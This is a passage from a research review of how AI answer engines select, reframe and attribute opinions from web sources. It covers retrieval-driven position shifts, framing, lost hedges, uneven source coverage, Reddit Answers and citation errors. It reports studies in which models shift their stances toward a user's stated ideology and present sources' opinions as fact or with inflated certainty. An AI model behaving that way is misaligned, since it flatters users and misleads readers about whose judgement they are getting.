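A better test is to check which side the answer takes. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 disputed issues, with arguments for and against, from ProCon.org, the debate site Poudel and Weninger had used to test search engines. Some of the questions were leading ("Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?"), so they had a model rephrase the questions neutrally. They then asked models to choose between two positions after reading no arguments, arguments from one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers from both sides. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten most divisive, repeating each prompt 15 times.

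The models' positions generally moved towards the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split at first on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than a similarity score, because the question had not changed and so the arguments must have made the difference.

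A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. When the prompt contained only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B's answers matched the critics' position every time. Adding one argument in favour of the law reduced this to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted the model's position by more than 50% on at least one issue. If answer engines behave like this, failing to retrieve one page could reverse the answer, even if that page would have been a small part of the model's input.

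Some opinions were harder to change. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it had read anything. Each of the five models tested on every issue kept its position on some issues even after reading one-sided arguments. Occasionally such arguments had the opposite effect. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one.

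The results for Claude Opus 4 may be the most relevant to answer engines. When the prompt contained no arguments, it refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones. A company could therefore train a model to stay out of political disputes and find that the training no longer works once the model can search the web.

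Triedman and Shmatikov forced the models to pick a side, which most users of an answer engine don't do. A model given three paragraphs might have described both positions and said who held them. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date.

### Which source wins when they disagree

An answer engine usually retrieves several pages, which may contradict one another. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what determines which page a model's answer agrees with. They had GPT-4 write contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages supporting "yes" and "no". They then paired paragraphs from opposing sides, told a model to answer from each pair alone, and counted how often its answer matched each paragraph's position.

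The model's answer tended to agree with paragraphs that closely matched the question. Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs to find out why. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more objective didn't make the model more likely to adopt its answer, and sometimes made it less likely. Putting "The following text is about the question" at the top, followed by the question, did make it more likely, although this added no support for the paragraph's answer.

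If models do judge pages this way, a campaign group that uses the user's exact question as its headline has an advantage over a careful report that answers it on page 14. But the evidence is early and comes from models such as Llama 2 and Claude Instant. GPT-4, the most capable model tested, showed no correlation between matching the question and winning. Triedman and Shmatikov also object that the questions were not neutral, and "Are electric cars really green?" does invite a suspicious answer. This objection is weaker against the editing experiment, which compared versions of the same paragraph under the same question.

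In the aspartame example, one of the "no" paragraphs comes from Reuters, but much of it quotes trade bodies for sweeteners and soft drinks criticising a cancer agency's review. If a model repeats this paragraph's conclusion and drops the quotation marks, the industry's judgement will appear in the answer with a link to a news agency.

Wan and colleagues left out the pages' addresses, so the models had to rely on the text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the news outlet's name. The study gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

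An outlet's reputation is reasonable evidence of its standards, so these preferences weren't necessarily mistakes. However, Khan and colleagues also used real stories from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events, and found that the models' choices depended largely on the outlet and much less on the content. Telling the models to ignore the source made little difference. The researchers think this helps explain why models in earlier studies selected so many left-leaning stories. A model may select a story because of the newspaper's name, and readers then get the newspaper's outlook as well. The experiments tested which story a model selects, not what it would write after reading several.

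In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of facts can slant a written answer even when every sentence is true. They also used AllSides, with 1,907 questions and a left, a centre and a right article for each. GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from each article separately. The team split these answers into individual facts and picked out those that came from only one of the three articles. An automatic system, which they had checked against human judgements, labelled about 5,200 of those facts as slanted, meaning that including them could sway a reader. The team then gave other models all three articles and checked which facts still appeared in their answers.

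On a subset of 500 questions, eight models reproduced 41% to 66% of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the leaning of the article, but only 35% to 54% of the other facts. Every model reproduced a larger share of the slanted facts than of the others. Omissions are not surprising, since each answer condenses three articles into 60 to 130 words. The comparison is rough because the two figures are averages over different sets of questions. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that slanted facts are often vivid, which may be why the journalist chose them.

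In both the Qwen and Llama families, a model about ten times larger reproduced more of the slanted facts from all three kinds of outlet than the smaller one did, though some of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues also conclude that models "selectively amplify" the bias of certain political leanings, but the evidence is thin. In the main test, four models reproduced more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but the gap was only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any model. Several newer models reproduced the centre's slanted facts most often. The answers also left out a third or more of the slant, so "amplify" seems the wrong word.

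The study found that balanced sources don't guarantee an unslanted answer. Each model had one article from each side, so correcting a biased retriever would not have solved the problem. The study doesn't show whether the answers named the outlets, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted. The newest models tested date from 2025.

### What happens when a system uses only part of a page

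A system can change a page's slant without changing its wording. Google's ordinary results have long included snippets, the short extracts beneath each link. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared snippets from political searches in October 2018 with the pages they came from.

They first built a list of partisan terms from the speeches and letters of 39 American politicians. Each term's score was its frequency in Republican texts minus its frequency in Democratic texts, divided by the sum of the two. Scores could range from −1, for a term only Democrats used, to 1, for a term only Republicans used. "Climate crisis" scored −0.91 and "death tax" 0.98. By this measure, 54% to 58% of snippets were more partisan than their page, and 19% to 24% leaned the opposite way.

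Hu and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Google had designed the system to do this. Snippets tended to come from near the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan terms and quotations from politicians. Chance may also explain part of the result, because one loaded phrase can determine the score of a short snippet but barely affects the score of a whole article.

Before the 2020 election, experts worried that Google was misrepresenting its sources' positions on California's ballot propositions. Lurie audited the search results in *Google Says So(S)* and found that most snippets took no clear stance.

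Summaries by language models also seem to reflect the beginning of a text more than the rest. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) divided product reviews and news interviews into thirds and found that summaries were, on average, slightly more similar to the first third than to the others. In 4.0% to 7.6% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. A summary of a review that starts with praise and ends with a complaint may therefore sound more positive than the review itself.

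A slanted part of a page can influence a model more when the model reads less of the page. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged a story to be. When the models could also read the article, the bias in their severity judgements fell by 54% to 80%. An answer engine that reads only titles and extracts would lose much of this protection.

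### Framing that the sources did not contain

Models can also add a framing. The summaries of BBC News articles that Pastorino and Moosavi studied, which include the South African "growing scandal", are often relevant here but don't settle the question. They had three language models vote on whether each of 15,499 summaries, written by 27 systems, presented its story with a particular interpretation. They then used expert judgements on 320 summaries to correct for the three models' errors.

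Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed the news more than human writers did. People framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the more capable models framed a larger share. People framed only 31% of their summaries on health and science, and many of the larger models framed more. Size may not be the reason, because within a family of models the larger versions tended to frame slightly less. Some of the small models may also have written too badly for readers to recognize any framing.

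Because Pastorino and Moosavi did not compare the summaries with the articles, their rates combine framing carried over from the articles with framing the systems added. Length may also affect the rates, since texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83. Many of the systems are outdated (one is GPT-2), so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Alessa and colleagues compared summaries with the original texts, though on a cruder measure. They had GPT-4o-mini label 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews as positive, negative or neutral, and then label four models' summaries of these texts the same way. For the reviews, the label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, it changed in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases.

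At least two-thirds of the changes in the reviews were towards neutral, most often from positive, which is filtering. For example, a summary might say that a customer owns the headphones when the review said the customer loved them. In the news interviews, slightly more than half of the changes were towards neutral, but most of the others were from neutral to negative. Changes from neutral to negative made up 7.3% to 8.6% of all the news summaries, and some may be cases of addition.

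Changes in sentiment between a source and its summary may also have other explanations. If one guest on a programme is gloomy and the other cheerful, a summary that concentrates on the first will be negative without adding anything. The sentiment labels may be wrong, particularly for texts on the border between neutral and negative. Sentiment is also not the same as a value judgement. "The earthquake killed 40 people" is negative but doesn't take a side, while "the council finally acted" is fairly positive and does. The models in this study, including GPT-3.5-turbo, are also out of date.

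Another way to check whether models add their own framing is to give different models the same articles. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT to write neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets. The researchers measured how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's article about the same event. The results differed significantly between models, and the reports can't explain the differences because every model was given the same ones.

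This still doesn't prove that any model added a judgement, because the models may have selected different parts of the same reports. The measure was again cosine similarity, and a summary that keeps a senator's quotation will score as more similar to any outlet that also used it.

### The wording of the question

The user can also supply a framing, before the engine has found any sources. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models without retrieval, using ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It called a shift towards the user's apparent position "ideological mimicry". Several of the models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, came out in 2026, so this evidence is more recent than most of the research on sources.

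One test used pairs of questions that differed only in their politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The closed models differed widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of the pairs, while the other two did so in at most 0.9%. Reversals were less common when the models wrote free text, at 9.8% for the open-weight models and 1.2% for the closed ones.

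In a second test, the questions contained an assumption, for instance that immigration puts pressure on public services or helps the economy grow. These assumptions changed the models' positions by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. The larger figure is harder to interpret because a model can agree that immigration puts pressure on hospitals without wanting less immigration. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they may partly have measured agreement with the assumption.

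The third test gave the models a short biography of the user. Their answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology, and answers for liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Age, race, gender and education had little effect. But Minici and colleagues found that telling a model about the reader's politics did not significantly change which news outlets it chose. The two teams used different models and tasks, but if both results hold for answer engines, a liberal and a conservative could see the same links beneath answers that lean in different directions.

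In a working answer engine, the user's wording affects both the search and the written answer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change the question while keeping the pages the same, and then do the reverse.

Even a fixed question can contain its own framing. One question Lai and colleagues used was how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina special election. According to the resulting answer, the association "significantly influenced" the victory by energising Republicans. The articles may have supported this, but the question already presupposed that the association made a difference.

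## What is lost when sources are rewritten as one answer?

On a web page, a value judgement usually comes with signs that it is somebody's opinion. Suppose a landlord in the invented city with the new rent law writes on a forum: "I let two flats, and I think this law might push owners like me to sell. My sister lets one and disagrees." An answer engine could turn this into "The law pushes small owners to sell." The new sentence is shorter and clearer, but it leaves out who holds the opinion, that she was unsure, that she was talking about her own flats, and that another owner disagreed.

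A rewrite can drop any one of these and keep the others. "One landlord says the law pushes small owners to sell" names the speaker but leaves out the doubt. Only the loss of the speaker counts as laundering by definition, but the other losses can make a judgement look better established than it was in the source, even if the engine attributes it correctly.

### The speaker

Some of the best evidence that AI answers lose track of who said what comes from journalists, who could compare the answers with their own reporting. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 6% of 2,709 answers, journalists found significant problems with how the assistant attributed opinions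 or separated them from fact.

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Both answers meet the first two conditions for laundering.

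The rate is probably higher than 6% among answers that contain opinions, because many of the questions were factual ("How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?") and an answer without opinions can't misattribute any. The rate varied from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter than others.

Answer engines sometimes attribute opinions to the wrong person or organisation. In examples from the BBC and EBU report, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with the views of Ukraine's economy minister, and Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics. The engines also added judgements. ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for a claim that Trump's methods were "simplistic, even flawed", but RTBF had used neither word. The report's journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of the answers that drew on a broadcaster's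 content or claimed to.

Automatic tests can easily miss such errors. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applied two standard measures of summary quality, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, to summaries of a toy debate. Both penalised paraphrasing more than leaving out a speaker or crediting the wrong one. The paper proposes a better method, which is to have a model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone and then compare it with what the speaker said. If the summary credited the tenants' union with the landlords' argument, both reconstructions would be wrong.

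### The hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" or "the evidence suggests". *Answer Bubbles* counted hedges in AI answers to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics from religion to sport. The researchers put the queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without search, Google's AI Overviews, and Perplexity's search running on a Grok model. They also collected Google's ordinary results to compare the sources. A program counted the words in each answer that appear on standard lists of tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") and certainty words ("always", "never").

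| System | Tentative words per 1,000 | Certainty words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 15 | 7 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 10 | 5 |
| Perplexity with Grok | 22 | not reported |

Tentative language was 40% less common in GPT with search than in GPT without it, and 60% less common in Google's overviews. Certainty words were also rarer in both, but by a smaller margin, so the ratio of certainty words to tentative words was 0.49 in both, compared with 0.39 in GPT without search. Perplexity's answers hedged only slightly less than those of GPT without search.

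The paper concludes that these systems present information more assertively than their sources warrant. The word counts can't establish this, because they compare the answers with those of a model that had no sources. That model may well have hedged because it lacked the information, and there is less reason to write "probably" about the date of a battle after looking it up. Google's overviews also come from a different model, Gemini, so the larger drop may have little to do with search. Testing the paper's conclusion requires comparing a text with its rewritten version.

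In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models single sentences from scientific papers and radiologists' reports, and asked for paraphrases, plain-language versions for patients, or versions in the style of the *New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed its main finding with greater certainty, without being told which was which. The team checked these judgements against those of 129 people. People often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgements matched their average opinion better than a typical individual's did.

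In one example, a radiologist had listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a chest scan, but a small Qwen model's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease. Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and they did so in up to 75.3% of cases for the newspaper versions. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Among the exceptions, Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

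Human journalists also change the certainty of the scientific findings they report. By the same measure, 23.9% of real news sentences differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' newspaper versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists weren't doing quite the same task. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the newspaper sentences, fewer than the smaller Claude models did, but the full-size GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

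Belem and colleagues noticed that some models wrote newspaper sentences with openings like "Scientists have discovered". These rewrites still attribute the claim to someone, if only to unnamed scientists, but they remove the doubt. An answer engine that attributes every judgement could make the same mistake, for example by writing that a charity "says" a policy failed when the charity said that it may have failed.

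Answer engines usually condense whole pages, so the team's test on 500 academic abstracts may be more relevant. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The team considers this result preliminary because it validated the method less thoroughly for longer texts.

Repeated paraphrasing can make overstated certainty more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20% of cases after paraphrasing them once, and in 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. This could matter if answer engines increasingly retrieve pages that other models have written, though the experiment tested only a single model rewriting itself.

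A summary can also make a claim stronger by dropping its limits. "The drug helped the 60 patients in this trial" is narrower than "The drug helps patients", though neither sentence contains a hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 language model summaries with scientific abstracts and found that the summaries were twice as likely to contain a generalised conclusion.

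Some hedges may disappear before the model writes anything. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) used retrieval to shorten the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges became significantly rarer, while the rate of formal hedges did not change significantly. If the same happens in answer engines, they may drop "I'm not sure, but" more readily than "the evidence is limited", and informal writers will seem more certain than they were.

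### How much of the answer comes from each page

An engine may also cite a page but use very little of it. *Answer Bubbles* measured this using each system's answers to 1,100 queries. A language model split each answer into single factual statements, and a second model estimated how likely each passage of about 100 words from the cited pages was to support each statement. The researchers took the page's highest passage score for each statement and averaged these scores to get the page's "coverage", which is roughly the share of the answer that the page supports.

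Their Equal Coverage measure (EC) is the average distance of the pages' coverage from the mean. For K pages with coverage p₁ to p_K and mean p̄:

EC = (|p₁ − p̄| + |p₂ − p̄| + … + |p_K − p̄|) / K

Suppose an answer about the rent law cites three pages, and coverage is 0.7 for the tenants' union, 0.5 for the newspaper and 0.3 for the landlords' association. The mean is 0.5, so the distances from it are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. EC is the average of these distances, about 0.13. If all three pages supported equal shares of the answer, EC would be 0.

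EC would be the same if the union and the landlords swapped places, so it measures how unevenly an answer uses its sources but not which side benefits. Like the claim-fidelity test that Xu and colleagues used, it also can't detect when an answer leaves out who made a judgement. The instructions for splitting an answer into statements include "Do not use reported speech", so a judgement attributed to its source and the same judgement stated as fact would presumably look alike before the scoring began.

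The average EC was 0.164 for GPT with search, 0.177 for Google's overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. But these averages cover different sets of queries. On the 338 queries for which both GPT and Google had a usable score, GPT averaged 0.159 and Google 0.166, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The results by page type are more revealing. The researchers calculated how far each type's coverage was above or below the average for all the pages cited in the same answer. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

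| Type of cited page | GPT with search | Google's AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Forums and social media | too few to measure | −22.1 | too few to measure |
| Highly subjective | −2.3 | −3.2 | −3.8 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |

When Google's overviews cited a Reddit thread, they tended to take much less from it than from the other pages. A reader who sees Reddit among the links may reasonably assume that ordinary people's experiences shaped the answer, when most of it came from elsewhere. The gap for negative pages could mislead readers in a similar way. If it holds for product reviews, an angry complaint about a dishwasher might be linked below an answer that relies on pages praising the machine. Such filtering would favour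 the manufacturer. However, as with the sentiment labels for summaries, a page can have a negative tone without criticising anything.

Part of the pattern comes from the scoring method. A long page has more passages, so it is more likely to contain one that seems to support a statement. When the researchers scored a smaller sample by the average of each page's passages instead of the best one, Google's shortfall for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Forum posts are often short, so the same effect may explain some of the 22.1-point gap. The study also can't show that any page deserved more space, since a Reddit thread may have repeated what Wikipedia had already covered. The researchers did not measure ideology, so the results give no reason to think that these gaps favour the left or the right.

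### The first person

Reddit has its own answer engine, Reddit Answers, which searches only the site's discussions. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it with 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 communities, on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They ran every question three times and collected the 14.68 million comments in the discussions behind the answers, so they could compare the comments that Reddit Answers used with others in the same thread.

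A comment's score from user votes was the best predictor of whether it appeared in an answer. Comments that appeared typically had a higher score than 91% of the comments in their thread, compared with 45% for the rest. A rise of one standard deviation in this ranking multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88. Some 92% of the selected comments replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. Selected comments also tended to be early, with a median of 1.2 hours after the post, against 5.9 hours for the others. Early comments get votes partly because they are early, so a high score is weak evidence that most people in the discussion agreed.

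A comment's style was also linked to its odds of selection. A standard-deviation increase in formality raised the odds by 49%, and language telling people what they should or must do raised them by 7%. The same increase in the language of personal experience, such as "I", "felt" and the past tense, lowered the odds by 21%. Voters had similar tastes, which explains part of this. After the team accounted for each comment's score, position and age, formality still raised the odds by 21% and personal experience still lowered them by 14%. These are correlations, and formal comments may answer the question better, but the main results held up when the researchers tested their sensitivity to this possibility.

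The comments that Reddit Answers uses lose much of their personal character. "I", "me" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of those in the answers. Goyal and colleagues also put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search, and first-person words made up 0.3% and 0.9% of the answers. Both shares were higher than that of Reddit Answers, even though these two models almost never cited Reddit and Reddit Answers relied entirely on people's accounts of their own lives.

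Some of this loss is unavoidable and even desirable. Reddit Answers would mislead readers if it wrote "my landlord", because it has no landlord. It matters more whether it reports an experience ("One tenant got her deposit back by going to court") or turns it into general advice ("Going to court gets your deposit back"). Counting first-person words can't distinguish the two, but retelling experiences in the third person would still require the past tense. In the study, words marking the past fell from 2.7% to 0.9%, which suggests that much of the testimony became general advice. However, Reddit Answers also prints short quotations with links to the comments, so readers can find some of the original testimony.

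Hedging, however, increased from 4.0% of the words in the comments to 4.7% in the answers, and expressions of certainty fell by 14%. People on Reddit can be very sure of themselves, and the engine seems to have toned them down. Together with the results for scientific text, this suggests that models may pull everything towards a similar, moderately confident tone, though no study has tested this directly. If they do, a careful scientist would sound more certain than she was, and a stranger with strong views about divorce would sound more thoughtful.

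### Disagreement

An answer can preserve every hedge in its source and still leave out one side of a debate. In one case from the BBC and EBU report, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one. The article contained both, so the search can't have caused the omission.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured one-sided answers on a larger scale. In August 2025, the researchers put 168 debate questions to nine systems, including "deep research" modes, which search for longer and write long reports. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against the position in the question. GPT-5 with search gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of the questions, and its deep research mode to 54.7%. Perplexity's ordinary search did so for more than 83%, and Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode for 94.8%.

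Nearly all the answers from Copilot's Think Deeper mode were one-sided, but the team found none that were both one-sided and written with the greatest confidence. A cautious tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer has left anything out.

These rates probably overstate how often engines erase disagreement between their sources. The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an engine that lists reasons is doing what the user asked. The team also counted answers with no arguments for either side as one-sided. Most importantly, the team did not check whether the cited pages contained both sides, so an answer may have been one-sided because the engine had found only one side. In one example, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate question. The opposing arguments were clearly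 available on the web, but the system may have searched for different pages each time.

An answer can include both sides and still rank one above the other. In the debate test by Grossman and colleagues, an AI Overview that opened with a yes or a no might still present both sides further down. Readers who stop after the first sentence will see the yes or no but won't learn from the answer that the question is disputed.

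Aral and colleagues compared the text of AI search results with that of ordinary results and found less variety in the AI results in every category of query. To check whether style explained the difference, they had a model paraphrase a sample of both in the same way, and the difference remained. One would expect this if a single answer replaces several separately written texts. It doesn't show that disagreement disappeared, because ten web pages can cover different things and still agree completely.

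Reddit's answer engine, Reddit Answers, leaves out much of the dissent on the site before it starts writing. Only 0.53% of the comments it used had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. Comments that Reddit had marked as controversial had about 26% lower odds of selection than others in the same thread. Comments are often unpopular because they are wrong or rude, so a good engine would leave many of them out. But in a dispute over values, a low score may only mean that the writer is in the minority.

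The omitted views can also change from one run to the next. Goyal and colleagues repeated their questions about five hours apart. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts in only 41.8% of cases for questions from large communities and 24.6% for those from small ones. When the posts were the same, the text was nearly identical 89.6% of the time for large communities and 74.8% for small ones. When the posts differed, the text was almost never that similar, so most of the variation came from which posts the search retrieved. Two people who ask Reddit Answers on the same afternoon whether to lend money to a brother may therefore get answers based on different people's judgements but written in the same even tone.

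### Does a factual style help a judgement survive?

These results suggest that engines may filter out openly opinionated text but carry over judgements written in a confident, factual style. For example, a model asked for a neutral answer might leave out "I'm furious about this unfair law" because it looks like an opinion. It might repeat "The law places an unfair burden on small owners" because that looks more like a finding, even though it contains the same judgement.

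Answer engines may use less from openly subjective sources while keeping slant that is presented as fact. This is an inference from several results, and no study has tested it directly. *Answer Bubbles* found that highly subjective pages supported less of the answer than other pages did, while pages with more certainty words and more causal language ("because", "therefore") supported more. Reddit Answers favoured formal comments over personal ones. In the earlier experiment with left, centre and right articles, models reproduced a larger share of slanted facts than of other facts, so they don't filter out slant in general.

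Other evidence is less favourable. When Wan and colleagues made the tone of a paragraph more objective, models did not become more likely to adopt its answer. The gaps for subjective pages were also only two to four percentage points, and the scoring may have caused some of them. The scoring is based on passages that support factual statements, so a page full of "I think" may seem to support very little even if the answer has adopted its conclusion. Both audits measured the style of the sources and did not check whether a particular judgement reached the answer.

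If the hypothesis is right, filtering would treat sources unequally. A trade association can pay someone to write its complaint as a report with numbered findings. A tenant who writes "I was in tears" may have just as good a point, but her page would lose more of its influence, and leaving her out would make the answer look more neutral. The COVID-19 articles that used seemingly rigorous statistics to promote disputed drugs would also benefit from the filtering.

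A direct test would put the same judgement in two versions of a page, one openly opinionated and one written as fact. The versions would match in length, factual content, publisher and position in the prompt, and the question and all the other pages would stay the same. Researchers would run each version many times, because answers vary, and repeat the test with judgements from the opposing side. People would then record whether each answer included the judgement and whether the sentence said whose it was. If the hypothesis is correct, answers should repeat the judgement without attribution more often when it comes from the version written as fact, and omit or attribute it more often when it comes from the opinionated version. If the results are the same for both versions, writing style does not explain which judgements are presented as neutral.

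## Do citations show readers whose judgement they are reading?

When an answer engine states somebody's judgement in its own voice, it usually puts a link after the sentence. Researchers have tested such links in several ways, and newer engines do better than the first ones. But even an accurate link can leave readers unaware that the sentence is an opinion, or whose opinion it is.

### What the standard test asks

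*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. Annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

To decide whether pages supported a sentence, the annotators asked whether the sentence would be right if it began "According to cited webpages". This works well for facts. But suppose an engine writes about the invented rent law, "The law is a long-overdue protection", and links to the tenants' union. The annotator has to judge the sentence "According to the tenants' union's page, the law is a long-overdue protection." That is true, so the engine passes, even though the annotator has in effect added an attribution that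 the reader doesn't see.

An engine that answered the whole question by copying three of the union's verdicts, each with a link to the union's page, would score 100% on both measures. Copying may even be one of the easiest ways to score well, because copied text usually matches its source. Liu and colleagues found that the answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. They suspected that this was because engines that copied or closely paraphrased their pages had more accurate citations but gave less helpful answers.

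The test was designed to catch unsupported statements, and it does. These now seem to be much rarer. In this year's audit of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues classed 11.0% of claims as unsupported. The two audits counted different things, but the gap between their results is large. But better scores on such tests don't mean that laundering has become rarer.

### Which publisher gets the credit

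A link should at least lead to the right publisher. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested this on eight engines in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each engine an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

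The engines answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's error rate was 37% and Grok 3's was 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

Some of the engines also linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL. With a factual report, this mainly hurts the publisher, which loses the visit. But when an engine repeats an opinion column's verdict on a tax and cites "Yahoo News", readers can't tell whether the column first appeared in a business paper or a socialist magazine. Licensing deals didn't reliably help. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, has a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the *Chronicle*.

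Few people use an answer engine to identify excerpts. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and the systems it tested are now out of date. When asked for comment, OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy, but it did not address the findings.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer chatbots on a more natural task. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the mostly Stanford-based team generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search, and four answered more than 90% correctly. In a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots were given no answer options.

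The prompt included an instruction to cite sources, and the chatbots gave at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of answers. Chatbots that cited more often were not significantly more accurate, but with only six of them the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

Every question came from a BBC article, yet most of the chatbots rarely or never cited the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers, so a low figure may mean that a company respects its wishes. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher figure may reflect a more permissive attitude to crawling. The other chatbots usually found the same facts elsewhere.

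Each chatbot drew on its own mix of publishers. This matters little for the time of a car crash, which any reliable source can supply, but more for an account of who caused a crisis. English Wikipedia was the most common source for questions in Hindi, ahead of every Hindi outlet. The choice of source could even change the facts in an answer. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%.

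Gemini's links were also hard to audit because the researchers received them as redirect addresses. These lead to the right page when clicked but don't show beforehand which site it is on.

The study provides little evidence about opinions, since its questions were about places, dates, figures and exact quotations. Of the 1,497 errors, the team classed 67 as attaching a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and 23 as dropping or misusing a qualifier such as "proposed". Questions about disputed judgements might well produce more errors of both kinds.

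### Naming the source in the sentence

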